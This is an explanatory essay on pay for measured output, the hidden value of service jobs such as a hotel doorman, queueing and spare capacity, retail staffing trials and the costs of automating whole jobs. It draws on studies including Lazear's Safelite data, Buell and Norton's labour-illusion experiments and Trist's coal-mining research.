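The strongest evidence in favour of paying for a measured quantity comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its fitters from hourly wages to a piece rate for each windscreen they installed. The economist Edward Lazear studied the records of about 3,000 workers over 19 months and published the results in 2000. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and profits rose too.

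About half of the increase came from the same people doing more work. Lazear could measure this by comparing each fitter's output before and after the change, because the company introduced piece rates gradually. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, since paying by the windscreen attracts fast workers and gives them a reason to stay. A whole industry may not get this second gain, because one company's fast recruits have often left another.

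Several features of the job made the measure safe. Windscreens are easy to count, and installing them was nearly all the company wanted its fitters to do. A badly fitted windscreen soon leaks or cracks, and the company could trace it to the fitter, who had to replace it in unpaid time and pay for the new glass. This discouraged careless speed. In the multitask model's terms, the piece rate covered quantity and the repair rule covered quality, so little valuable work went unrewarded. The company also guaranteed a minimum close to the old hourly wage, which gave slower fitters less reason to resent the change.

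Lazear measured output but not motives, so some fitters may have lost a little pride in their work. If they did, the money raised output by much more than the lost pride reduced it. An employer who mainly wants more windscreens fitted can reasonably accept that trade. It would be a worse trade in a hospice, where a nurse's concern for her patients is a large part of what the employer needs.

### What decides the outcome

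Payment for results is safest in jobs like fitting windscreens, where the measure covers most of the work and mistakes come back to the person who made them. It is riskiest in work like calming a bereaved customer, which a supervisor can't reduce to a count without losing most of what matters.

Whether control helps or hurts can depend on how much goodwill there was beforehand. Suppose that six of a call centre's ten agents each spend 40 minutes a day helping new colleagues and the other four spend none, for a total of 240 minutes. The manager orders everyone to spend at least 10 minutes. The four comply, but the six take offence and cut back to 25 minutes each, so the total falls to 190. If only two agents had been helping, the same order and the same cutback would have raised the total from 80 minutes to 130. Managers who think their staff are lazy will tend to expect the second result,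 but more of their staff may already be helping than they think.

The experiment in Senegal fits this pattern because the largest donors reduced their gifts the most. Lancker and colleagues therefore advise caution about introducing payments where people already contribute voluntarily, especially if many of them give more than the payment would cover. The risk is lower where nobody contributes yet.

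People also react to what they think a rule implies about them. When the experimenters imposed the minimum in Kosfeld and Falk's game, agents gave more than when the principal chose the same minimum. In later experiments by other researchers, a minimum that both sides had agreed on often did not reduce effort, and agents no longer held back effort in response to the minimum when it also applied to the principal. A manager who wants to record her agents' calls might therefore do better if the rule also covers her own.

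Being open about monitoring improves staff attitudes but probably doesn't reduce stress. In an earlier version of their meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid and colleagues found that staff had more positive attitudes towards employers who monitored them openly and less invasively. Siegel and colleagues tested whether the purpose employers gave for monitoring made a difference, but the samples were too small to show one clearly. Firms should not expect to undo the effects of constant monitoring by announcing it well.

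Letting staff choose may protect their understanding of the goal. In a follow-up experiment, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who had helped select their firm's strategy were less prone to surrogation, while those who had only discussed it were not. The managers chose a strategy, not a measure, so applying the result to measures involves some guesswork. But it suggests that a call centre will gain little by consulting its agents on a new target and then picking one itself. Agents with a free choice might pick a number that is easy to raise, so the manager could let them choose from three or four that she would accept.

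## What customers value that cost accounts leave out

Safelite could safely pay its fitters by the windscreen because fitting windscreens was nearly all it wanted from them. Most service jobs include things that nobody has written down. A firm that replaces the person doing the job can lose those things even if the remaining staff work as well as before. The best-known example, a hotel doorman, comes from Rory Sutherland, vice-chairman of the advertising agency Ogilvy in Britain.

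### The doorman fallacy

In *Alchemy* (2019), quoted in *AI and the Hotel Doorman*, Sutherland describes a hotel that defines its doorman's role as opening the door and then installs an automatic one. But the doorman also hails taxis, provides security, discourages vagrants, recognises returning guests and signals the hotel's status, so he may increase what the hotel can charge for a room. Sutherland uses the term *doorman fallacy* for the mistake of defining a job by its visible task, automating that task and losing the job's other value.

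Sutherland (2018) had used the doorman example a year earlier in *Reducing activities to their core misses the point*, where he complained that technologists often define an operation very narrowly, strip out everything else and automate what is left. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, he traces this habit to engineering, where you can usually ask what a part is for and get a single answer. That doesn't work for a mouth, which people use to breathe, eat, drink and speak. He adds that doormen also gossip with one another about problem guests, a function no job description would include.

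In the interview, Sutherland tells a version of the story in which consultants work out what the doorman costs, replace him, announce the saving and leave. Six months later, the hotel's listed room rate has halved and vagrants are sleeping in the entrance. Sutherland made up this ending to illustrate his argument, which would hold even if the outcome were less dramatic.

### How small a loss would cancel the saving

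*The Doorman Fallacy*, a podcast retelling of the story, gives the doorman's salary as $40,000 a year. Suppose an automatic door saves a hotel that amount. If the hotel fills 70 per cent of its 100 rooms, it sells 25,550 room-nights a year. The saving is gone if the average price it can charge falls by about $1.57 a night, or roughly half a per cent of a $300 rate. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of buying and maintaining the door.

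These figures also make the case for a doorman look stronger than it is, because one person working 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week. A guest who arrives at ten at night may never meet him. Staffing the entrance at all hours would take about 4.2 people and cost $168,000, and to cover that, their presence would have to raise the price of every room-night by $6.58. A luxury hotel might be able to charge that much more, but a motorway motel almost certainly could not.

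The accounts show the saving because payroll is $40,000 smaller and everyone knows why. Any loss is mixed up with everything else that affects room prices. Suppose the hotel's average monthly rate tends to vary by about $10 because of conferences, weather and competitors' offers. A comparison of the year before the change with the year after could then easily be wrong by $8 in either direction, so a fall of $1.57 would be too small to detect. The manager who removed the doorman could document the saving, but nobody could tell from the rates whether her decision had contributed to a bad year.

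But her critics could not show that the doorman had been worth his salary either, because the arithmetic shows only how little he needs to contribute to justify it. Evidence that customers value things missing from the accounts has to come from experiments on other services.

### How long a wait feels

A firm can measure waiting time exactly and still misjudge how customers experience it. In *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, Maister (1985) defined satisfaction as perception minus expectation, so a manager can change satisfaction without changing the service. He proposed that occupied time feels shorter than unoccupied time, and that waits feel longer when they are uncertain, unexplained or unfair. He also proposed that people are more impatient before their first contact with a service than after it has begun.

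Maister's evidence is mostly anecdotal. A hotel group had complaints about slow lifts and put up mirrors where guests waited. Complaints fell substantially, though the lifts were no faster. A walk-in clinic had a nurse take each patient's name and symptoms on arrival. Patients were treated no sooner, but in surveys they were pleased with the "reduced waiting times". Maister thinks this was because they no longer feared the clinic had forgotten them.

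Maister presented his propositions as ideas for others to test. According to Scientific American, Dan Zakay of Tel Aviv University tested the one about occupied time with two groups of 50 people. Both groups waited equally long, one with nothing to do and the other with a television. On average, those with the television thought they had waited half as long. This supports Maister's claim that occupied time seems shorter, but people can underestimate a wait and still resent it.

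Not every distraction works. Maister thought that hold music annoys many callers because it has nothing to do with why they rang. He preferred a sports team's practice of playing highlights of the previous week's game. One caller who reached the receptionist demanded to go back on hold because a player was about to score. Munichor and Rafaeli argue that such fillers are especially important on the telephone, where a waiting caller has no other surroundings to react to.

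### When customers can see the effort

A bank customer can watch a teller count her money, but she can't see the work a cash machine does. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) suspected that people value automated services less because the work is hidden, and tested this in five experiments with simulated websites.

In the first experiment, 266 people searched for the same flight on a travel site. Some got results at once, and the others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. In half of the waiting conditions, people saw only a progress bar. In the rest, they also saw which airline sites the search had reached and the fares it was finding. Everyone received the same list of flights. People who saw this apparent work rated the service 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. The gap is nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Longer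 waits still lowered ratings in general.

In the second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one of which was instant, and said which they would choose. The table shows how many preferred the slower site.

| Wait | Slower site showed its work | Slower site showed only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

With only about 30 people in each cell, it is doubtful whether most customers would choose to wait. The difference between the columns is much harder to attribute to chance. Buell and Norton's third experiment also suggests caution. People who watched the work for 30 seconds rated the service 5.13, while those who got instant results rated it 4.76 or 4.97, depending on whether they first saw a list of the sites the search would cover. People who waited with only a progress bar rated it 3.82. Visible effort may therefore do more to make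 up for a wait than to make waiting attractive.

The same experiment helps to explain why. One group saw the list of sites, then only a progress bar while they waited. They estimated that the search had covered about 53 sites, nearly double the estimate of people who watched the work, but they valued the service less. People who felt that the service had made an effort for them, and were grateful for it, tended to give higher ratings.

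When the result was bad, people rated a service lower if they had seen the effort behind it. In the last experiment, 280 people used a simulated dating site that showed each of them a supposedly ideal match. When the match's photograph was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated the site 2.47 on average, compared with 3.24 for people who saw the same match immediately. A call centre that tells callers how hard it is working on their problem should expect a similar reaction if it doesn't solve the problem.

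### When cooks can see the diners

In the examples so far, only the customer's opinion of the service has changed. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found signs that contact with customers can also improve the work. They studied a university dining hall where a wall hid the cooks from the people ordering grilled food. They put one iPad in the kitchen and another by the ordering point, with a silent video link that could run in either direction or both. Over two weeks they surveyed 328 diners, and a research assistant timed 589 orders.

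| Who could see whom | Satisfaction with the food (1–7) | Perceived value of the service (1–7) | Preparation time (neither = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.68 | 4.48 | 100 |
| Diners saw cooks | 4.87 | 4.43 | 95 |
| Cooks saw diners | 5.15 | 4.70 | 116 |
| Both | 5.49 | 5.19 | 87 |

When the cooks could see the diners but not be seen, satisfaction with the food rose by 10 per cent, though the diners did not know that anything had changed. The food had probably improved, and observers noticed that cooks were less likely to overcook it. When cooks and diners could see each other, satisfaction was 17.3 per cent above the starting level and orders took 13.2 per cent less time. The published version of *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* gives larger effects, with satisfaction up 22.2 per cent and order time down 19.2 per cent. One cook said that customers appreciate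 the work when they can see it, and that this made him want to improve.

A smaller study at another dining hall tested the effect of seeing the work separately from any change in the food. All 48 participants collected sandwiches that staff had made in advance, but some first queued where they could watch staff make other sandwiches. Those people thought more highly of the service, but not of their own sandwich. This fits the idea that seeing work changes opinions of the service, while better food requires the cooks to do something differently.

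The main study switched the links on and off for whole days and for two teams of cooks, so a good day or a popular dish could have affected hundreds of ratings at once. Only 18 per cent of diners noticed the iPads, so it is hard to see how a view of the kitchen could have influenced most of them. In a follow-up, people watched videos and imagined being the cook. Those who saw the customer said they would work harder, but the difference was not statistically significant when Buell and colleagues repeated the experiment. Nobody tested whether the benefits would outlast the novelty.

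Even so, two tablets are cheap compared with hiring another cook. They let the cooks see the customers they were cooking for. The monitoring software in earlier studies let managers watch staff, and it did not improve performance on average.

### The same service from a person or an AI

Customers in an online chat cannot see who is serving them or how much effort it takes, and they may have to guess whether it is a person at all. Researchers can therefore keep the service the same and change only what customers believe about it.

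Villanova (2026), in *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?*, reports on replies to reviews of health care providers. Readers often could not tell whether a person or an AI had written a reply, but they tended to be less satisfied when they learned that an AI had. This may make them less willing to consider the provider. Because satisfaction dropped only when readers learned who wrote the reply, the quality of the writing cannot explain the drop.

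University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes research in which customers disliked service bots even when the bots worked as well as people. Castelo, one of the researchers, called many of the bots then in use "pretty crappy", and customers may have expected the same of better ones. If so, their dislike could fade as they get used to bots that solve their problems. The study advised firms to buy a bot that is clearly better than a human agent or to offer customers a discount, which would make some of the loss show up in the accounts.

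Some customers mind being served by a chatbot more than others. *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like “just another customer”*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that people who pay for platinum cards can feel a chatbot lowers their status. Aruna Tatavarthy, one of the researchers, calls talking to a human the new status symbol. Human service would then signal status much as the doorman does, which suggests that a bank could lose its most profitable customers while its average satisfaction score barely changed.

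Making an AI friendlier can lower satisfaction, so an imitation of the doorman's greeting may be worse than no greeting. In the first study of *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a commercial dialogue with an AI. In one version, the AI added relational talk, meaning sociable remarks beyond the business at hand. Average satisfaction was 4.91 with this talk and 5.79 without it, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the plain version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen reader of the other about two times in three.

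These readers were judging a script, not trying to get a refund. The problem is common in this field. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) combined many experiments on automated agents and note that most measure attitudes such as trust, while only some measure behaviour such as choosing the automated agent. A lower rating for a bot doesn't show whether customers would pay even $1.57 more for a person. Field evidence is more useful to a firm. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a randomised experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas in real service chats, where AI improved the service in some circumstances and backfired in others.

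### Reasons to doubt the doorman

Sutherland's hotel is a thought experiment, but Amundsen retells the story as something that happened at an old hotel in Chicago, where taxis stopped less often and the lobby felt colder after management installed automatic doors. He doesn't name the hotel or give a source. Companies have since reversed some decisions to replace staff with AI, but those cases need their own evidence.

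Customers also often prefer the cheaper or faster option. Buell and Norton note that by 2008 people were making 70 per cent of travel reservations online, and a survey the next year found that more than three-quarters of customers banked online. Many of these people had a travel agent or a branch nearby and stopped going. In the flight experiment, most people chose instant results over a wait with only a progress bar. A hotel that removes its doorman and cuts its prices by $1.57 a night may well be giving its guests what they want.

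The doorman may also be worth his salary to the hotel but much less to everyone else. If he attracts guests by making the hotel look grander than the one across the road, the other hotel can hire a doorman too, and each will then pay $40,000 without gaining an advantage over the other. If he moves vagrants on, they may settle in the next doorway. But when he recognises a guest or finds her a taxi in the rain, he helps her without taking anything from anyone else.

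Firms can also manufacture perceived value by deceiving people. The websites in Buell and Norton's experiments were simulations that showed animated lists of airlines. In their fourth experiment, sites that claimed to search 36 sources did not get significantly higher ratings than sites that claimed to search three. A company could read this as advice to add a fake delay and display. Maister describes restaurants that quote a longer wait than they expect so that guests are pleased to sit down early. Hiding the use of AI from customers who would mind is a similar trick, and Villanova warns that the findings do not justify it.

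A fair test is whether the benefit would survive customers finding out how the firm produced it. The mirrors by the lifts and the kitchen window pass easily, since customers can see what they are. A search display passes only if it shows a real search. If the firm makes one up, it risks losing more trust than it gained. The clinic's nurse is a harder case, because patients were wrong to think they had waited less but right that somebody now knew they were there.

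The most serious difficulty is that anyone can defend any cost by claiming it has hidden value. A director who likes having a chauffeur can say that it impresses clients, and a department that holds a three-hour meeting every Monday can say that it builds trust. Neither claim is absurd, and the accounts would not show either benefit. Sutherland says in his interview with The Hub that organisations should allow space for ideas with no existing rationale. That is good advice for cheap experiments, but it would also protect a company's expensive habits.

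### How to tell a loss from an excuse

Before anyone cuts a cost, the people defending it should have to name what it provides, who benefits and what would get worse without it. For example, "returning guests book again because the doorman remembers them" is easier to check than "the doorman adds to the atmosphere", because it implies that repeat bookings will fall if he goes. The break-even figure then shows how large that fall would need to be to justify keeping him.

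Something cheaper might do the doorman's job. A receptionist can greet returning guests, and most travellers can now order a taxi on their phones, so that part of his value has probably shrunk. If two or three colleagues could take over all his tasks without neglecting their own, the hotel would save money. But each of them has a manager who also wants to cut costs, and a receptionist with a queue at the desk won't see who is loitering outside.

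The best evidence comes from removing the service at randomly chosen sites and keeping it at the others. Suppose a hotel chain does this with its doormen, and that the yearly change in room rate typically varies by about $5 between hotels for unrelated reasons. With ten hotels in each group, the chain would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of $6.58, the break-even figure for doormen at all hours. It would need about 80 hotels in each group to have a 50% chance of detecting a fall of $1.57. A company can therefore often test for large costs, and if it refuses, it is choosing not to know about them. A single hotel has to rely on judgement for small ones.

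The trial should also run long enough for guests to decide whether to return, and should count costs that appear in other budgets, such as extra security or more complaints at reception. A chain that looked only at its wage bill after three months would repeat the consultants' mistake, even if it used a control group.

Firms can sometimes test what customers value by giving them a choice. An insurer could sell the same policy with a chatbot, or with a named person to ring for £10 a year more. If hardly anyone paid the extra, that would be fairly strong evidence against a large hidden loss from using the chatbot. It would not be conclusive, because people buy insurance when nothing is wrong and may learn how much they value a person on the phone only after their kitchen has flooded.

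## Why cutting spare capacity raises waiting and error

An insurer that gives its customers a named person to ring must also pay her for the hours when nobody rings. If she spends six hours of an eight-hour day on the phone, her *utilisation* (the share of available working time in which staff or machines are busy) is 75 per cent. The other two hours look like waste in the accounts, which show their cost but nothing in return.

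When demand is irregular, short waits require some idle time. Three customers may ring within a minute, followed by nobody for half an hour, and she can't use the quiet half-hour to answer calls that haven't come yet. If customers rang at even intervals and every call took equally long, most of her idle time would be waste. With a six-minute call every six and a half minutes, she could be busy for 92 per cent of the day and nobody would ever wait.

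### How waits grow as staff get busier

The simplest model of a queue has one agent who takes callers in order. Calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most calls are fairly short and a few are very long. In the long run,

average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average call length

Suppose calls last six minutes on average and utilisation is 80 per cent, so a new caller has an 80 per cent chance of finding the agent busy. In this model a call in progress always has another six minutes to go on average, so it adds 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 minutes to the average wait. The new caller also has to wait for everyone already in the queue. Serving them takes 80 per cent of the average wait, because in any period the agent receives enough new calls to fill 80 per cent of it. The average wait is therefore 4.8 minutes plus 80 per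 cent of itself, or 24 minutes.

The same calculation gives a wait of 54 minutes at 90 per cent utilisation and 114 minutes at 95 per cent. Raising utilisation from 80 to 95 per cent cuts the staff cost per call by about 16 per cent but makes the wait almost five times as long.

Few real callers would wait 114 minutes. Many would hang up, which shortens the queue for the rest, and a desk that opened each morning with no queue would close before waits reached the long-run average. The model also assumes a steady flow of calls, so it can underestimate waits at a desk with a rush hour. An agent who is busy for 80 per cent of the day may face far more calls than she can answer at lunchtime. *Estimating the Impact of Understaffing on Sales and Profitability in Retail Stores* (Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan, 2015) compared hourly data from 41 stores of a large chain with a benchmark based on queueing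 theory, and found that the stores were systematically short of staff at peak hours.

### How far pooling helps

Most call centres have many agents and one shared queue, so no agent sits idle while a caller waits for another agent. When 100 agents are all busy on six-minute calls, one finishes about every four seconds. The table shows the average wait in the same model with more agents.

| Utilisation | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents |
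|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 1 minute | under 1 second |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 10 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 99% | 594 minutes | 58 minutes | 5 minutes |

A large centre can therefore run at 95 per cent without much trouble, but the wait still rises steeply beyond that. Going from 95 to 99 per cent saves another 4 per cent of staff cost per call but makes the wait almost nine times as long.

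Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review the rule that a service's spare capacity should grow with the square root of its workload. A call centre with enough calls to keep 25 agents constantly busy might employ 30, and one with enough for 400 might employ 420. Roughly a quarter of callers would have to wait in either centre, though utilisation is 83 per cent in the small one and 95 per cent in the large one. If a growing centre keeps the same number of spare agents, most of its callers end up waiting. A manager who applies a large centre's 95 per cent utilisation target to a small branch also leaves it with too little spare capacity.

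The rule in this form assumes that callers ring independently. After a storm floods a thousand kitchens, an insurer's customers all ring on the same morning, and a shared queue gives much less protection.

### What extra staff and steadier hours did for shops

Understaffed shops lose sales, but it is hard to tell how many. Managers schedule more people for the hours when they expect more customers, so a simple comparison would credit the extra staff with sales that would have happened anyway. In *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, Fisher, Gallino and Netessine avoided this problem by using random differences between a store's planned and actual staffing. If two people call in sick on an ordinary Tuesday, any drop in sales is more likely to come from their absence than from a lack of customers.

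Researchers estimated how revenue depended on staffing in each store of a large specialty retailer, tested the estimates by changing staffing in a few stores, and then applied the results across the chain. Over six months in 168 stores, revenue rose by 4.5 per cent. The gain in annual profit was nearly $7.4 million, or about $44,000 a store.

The retailer's results matched the predictions from past data, so a good season is a less likely explanation. But this was a single chain, and the effect varied greatly between its stores. The stores that could benefit from relatively more staff had high potential demand, nearby competitors and experienced managers. The study therefore supports setting staffing store by store, and a chain that added people everywhere could waste much of the money.

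Fisher, quoted in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), explains why retailers tend to cut payroll too far. A retailer that has promised investors a certain profit can cut it by 5 per cent for the last three weeks of a quarter and persuade itself that customers won't notice.

Williams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of steadier working hours at 28 Gap clothing stores in and around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They assigned 25 stores at random. The other three, which had helped develop the changes, stayed in the treatment group, making 19 treatment stores and nine control stores. All 28 already had a policy of publishing schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, so the trial measured only the effect of further changes.

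Managers in the treatment stores tried to keep shift times regular and give people the same shifts each week. They also offered a core team at least 20 hours a week, without a firm guarantee, and let staff swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of these stores received extra staff when the researchers expected the additional workers to raise sales.

According to *Doing Well by Doing Good*, the later journal article on the trial, sales rose by 3.3 per cent while the stores used 1.8 per cent less labour, so productivity rose by 5.1 per cent. The 2018 report put the rise in median sales at 7 per cent, but the peer-reviewed figure is safer to use. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the labour saving to greater effort and less lateness.

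The trial was small and included only stores whose managers had volunteered. It also combined five changes, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the extra staff. Working hours became only a little steadier. In weeks when the changes were in force, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes earlier or later than published, compared with 46 per cent in other weeks.

### Nursing homes under private equity

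A nursing home patient who rings for help and gets none may try to reach the toilet alone. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened to patients after private equity firms bought American nursing homes. These firms buy companies mainly with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years, so they have strong reasons to raise profits quickly.

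The data cover about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The study followed 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and counted deaths during the stay and in the 90 days after it. About one patient in six died in that time.

After the deals, death rates rose by only 0.3 percentage points relative to the trend at other homes. But the private-equity homes were also admitting healthier patients by then, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore made use of where patients live, since they tend to choose a home nearby. Someone whose nearest home is owned by private equity is more likely to go there, for reasons that should have little to do with her health. With this method, they estimated an increase in the death rate of about 2 percentage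 points, or 11 per cent of the average. The version that Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) published in *The Review of Financial Studies* has the same 11 per cent.

Staff cuts probably explain only a small part of this. After the deals, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, worked 2.8 per cent fewer hours, or about five minutes less per patient per day. Registered nurses, who are far fewer, worked about 10 per cent more. Using earlier research on staffing and deaths, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the lost front-line hours would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the total increase. The homes also did worse on inspections of care standards and kept some patients longer, and their interest payments more than tripled. The study is stronger evidence of how pressure for profit can affect care than of the effect of cutting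 spare capacity alone.

The pattern of deaths fits a loss of basic help. Mortality rose by about 14 per cent among lower-risk patients and 8 per cent among higher-risk ones, who depend more on registered nurses. But the method cannot fully account for how private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and some patients appeared no worse off.

Other research is less alarming. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of a decline in quality, though it did not examine deaths. Another study they cite found that private equity ownership increased the availability of nurses where homes faced strong competition and reduced it elsewhere.

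### What the utilisation figure leaves out

The queue formula holds an agent's speed and error rate constant however busy she is. Suppose a help desk with one agent runs at 90 per cent utilisation, and the pressure leads her to give more wrong answers, so that 5 per cent of all calls now lead to a repeat call. The repeat calls push utilisation up to nearly 95 per cent, which the utilisation report would show only as higher productivity, and the average wait doubles from 54 minutes to 108. The longer queue puts her under more pressure, which may lead to more mistakes.

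Tired people make more mistakes, and thin staffing makes long or badly timed shifts more likely. One Gap manager described bringing four people in at 3 a.m. to unpack a delivery, and another said a colleague had just left after 14 hours. Zeynep Ton, a management scholar at MIT, links common scheduling practices to rushed work, shortcuts, misplaced products and long checkout lines. strategy+business' *How Layoffs Can Hurt Profits* reports that her four-year study of a retailer with more than 260 stores found a direct link between staffing levels and profitability.

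A firm can also keep utilisation high by calling people in at short notice and sending them home when trade is slow. Demand is as irregular as before, but employees' hours now vary with it, so they can't plan childcare or count on their pay. Williams and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 80 per cent of American hourly workers said their hours changed from week to week, by an average of 38 per cent of their usual hours.

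Helping a colleague counts as idle time if the system records only calls. An agent who spends 40 minutes of an eight-hour day explaining complicated bills to new staff loses about eight percentage points of utilisation, so a manager who needs to raise utilisation by eight points will be tempted to cut this help first. An hour of training takes up 2.5 per cent of a 40-hour week, and that week's figures show only the lost hour, even though the training makes up for it if it later shortens six-minute calls by about nine seconds.

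### Lean production's reply

Advocates of *lean production*, the approach Toyota developed in its car factories, would object that this argument treats irregular demand and work as fixed. They argue that spare staff and stock often hide problems a firm could fix, and that the firm should first even out the work and then remove the slack it no longer needs.

Making calls more regular shortens waits even when utilisation stays high. A standard approximation, which John Kingman published in 1961, multiplies the wait from the simple formula by a factor for variability. The factor is 1 for the random calls in the simple model and 0 for perfectly regular ones. If a firm halves the relative spread of both call lengths and the gaps between calls, the factor falls from 1 to a quarter. At 95 per cent utilisation, this cuts the average wait from 114 minutes to about 29, not much longer than the 24 minutes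 at 80 per cent with random calls.

Firms also cause much of the variation themselves. At Gap, changes in the number of customers explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Some of the rest came from staff who couldn't work as planned, but store managers blamed much of it on headquarters, which changed promotions and deliveries at the last minute. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another spent 70 staff hours preparing for a senior management visit that never took place. A firm that stopped causing this variation could serve its customers as well as before with fewer staff hours.

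Many retailers give each store the bare minimum of staff hours, which researchers call lean scheduling. This removes slack without reducing variation. McKinsey's *Smarter schedules, better budgets* claims that lean retailing has cut operating costs by as much as 15 per cent, but that figure is the best result, not the usual one, and McKinsey advises companies on such programmes.

Organisations can reduce some variation in demand, but not all of it. A company can send out its bills on different days of the month so that fewer customers ring its call centre on the same day, and it can offer to ring people back at a quieter time. An emergency department has no control over when people have heart attacks, so it needs spare capacity however well its managers organise the work.

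### When cuts do no harm

Cutting spare capacity is fairly safe where utilisation is low. For a single agent with six-minute calls, raising utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent lowers the staff cost per call by 20 per cent and lengthens the average wait from four minutes to six. Raising it from 80 to 95 per cent saves less and adds 90 minutes to the average wait.

Merging queues can let a firm cut staff and still shorten waits. Suppose ten agents each have their own customers and are busy 80 per cent of the time, and callers wait 24 minutes on average. If the firm puts all the callers in one queue and employs nine agents, the average wait falls to about four minutes. But customers would lose their named agent, and some may have valued having one more than a quick answer.

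Gap's treatment stores also sold more with less labour after managers made the work steadier. This doesn't show that the stores could have cut the same hours without the other changes.

Agents can also fill quiet periods with work that can wait. Suppose an agent spends 80 per cent of her day on calls and most of the rest answering emails, which she drops whenever the phone rings. Her callers wait no longer than if she sat idle between calls. Her utilisation might be 95 per cent, the same as that of an agent who only takes calls and whose callers wait nearly two hours.

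## What is lost when whole jobs are automated to save money

A call-centre agent who answers emails between calls looks easy to replace, because software can now do both. Cutting spare capacity makes callers wait longer, but the firm keeps most of its staff and their knowledge. If it abolishes the whole job, it loses that knowledge too.

### From a list of tasks to a bill

Automating a job usually starts with a list of its tasks. For a call-centre agent, these might be changing addresses, explaining bills and settling disputes. The firm automates the most frequent tasks first, since those repay the cost of the software soonest, and takes the agents' wages out of next year's budget. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, cited in People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*, says companies have traditionally funded technology by finding savings elsewhere, often by cutting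 staff. The jobs may therefore go before anyone knows how well the software works.

The costs come later, often in other budgets. Some cases fit no category, and somebody still has to deal with them. The agents also had *tacit knowledge*, things they knew but had never written down, such as which error message means that a payment has gone through. A caller with a flooded kitchen wanted reassurance as well as a claim number. New agents used to learn on the easy cases, so automating those leaves the firm with no obvious way to train successors. The doorman fallacy is to list only a job's visible tasks, but automating the job would remove this training even if the list were complete.

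How often a task comes up is also a poor guide to how much work it takes. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, IBM's human-resources assistant resolves 94 per cent of routine queries, and the other 6 per cent still need a person. Suppose a call centre has the same split, with 940 simple contacts a day that take five minutes each and 60 difficult ones that take 40. Automating the simple ones removes 94 per cent of the contacts but only 66 per cent of the work. If the firm cut its staff by 94 per cent, the remaining staff would have less than a fifth of the time they needed. They would also spend an average of 40 minutes on each contact instead of about seven, so a manager who judged the team by its cost per call would think it had become far less efficient.

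IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, asks what happens in three to five years to a company that stops hiring beginners. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. ETV Bharat's *AI के भरोसे कंपनियों ने की छंटनी* (2026) also reports this result. Other causes may have contributed to this gap, but if employers keep hiring fewer beginners, they will later have fewer experienced people to choose from.

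### Coal miners and plant operators

The idea that a job is more than its tasks owes a lot to a 1951 study of British coal mining by Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a miner who had become a fellow of the Tavistock Institute. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* describes how small teams had dug coal by hand from short faces until machinery made it possible to work one very long face. The old teams largely ran themselves and did the whole job. Under the new method, one shift cut the coal, another moved the conveyor and a third loaded. If one shift fell behind, the next could not do its work, and no group was responsible for the whole cycle. The machinery was meant to help the miners, but it broke up the teams that had made the work manageable.

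Trist and other colleagues later compared two groups of 41 men who worked similar long coal faces with the same kind of equipment. In one group each man kept to a single task, while in the other the men switched tasks, shared their pay equally and organised the work themselves.

| | One task each | Self-managing group |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the face's potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts that fell behind the cycle | 69% | 5% |
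| Absence from work | 20.0% | 8.2% |

The comparison covers only two groups, and nobody assigned the men at random. Still, it suggests that managers could have brought in the machines without causing the damage. They had divided the work to suit the equipment, and a different division would have kept much of what the old teams provided.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about the people who remain after automation, mainly the operators of industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that he could not automate. The operators usually have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

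People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator may lose this skill after years of watching a screen, yet she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

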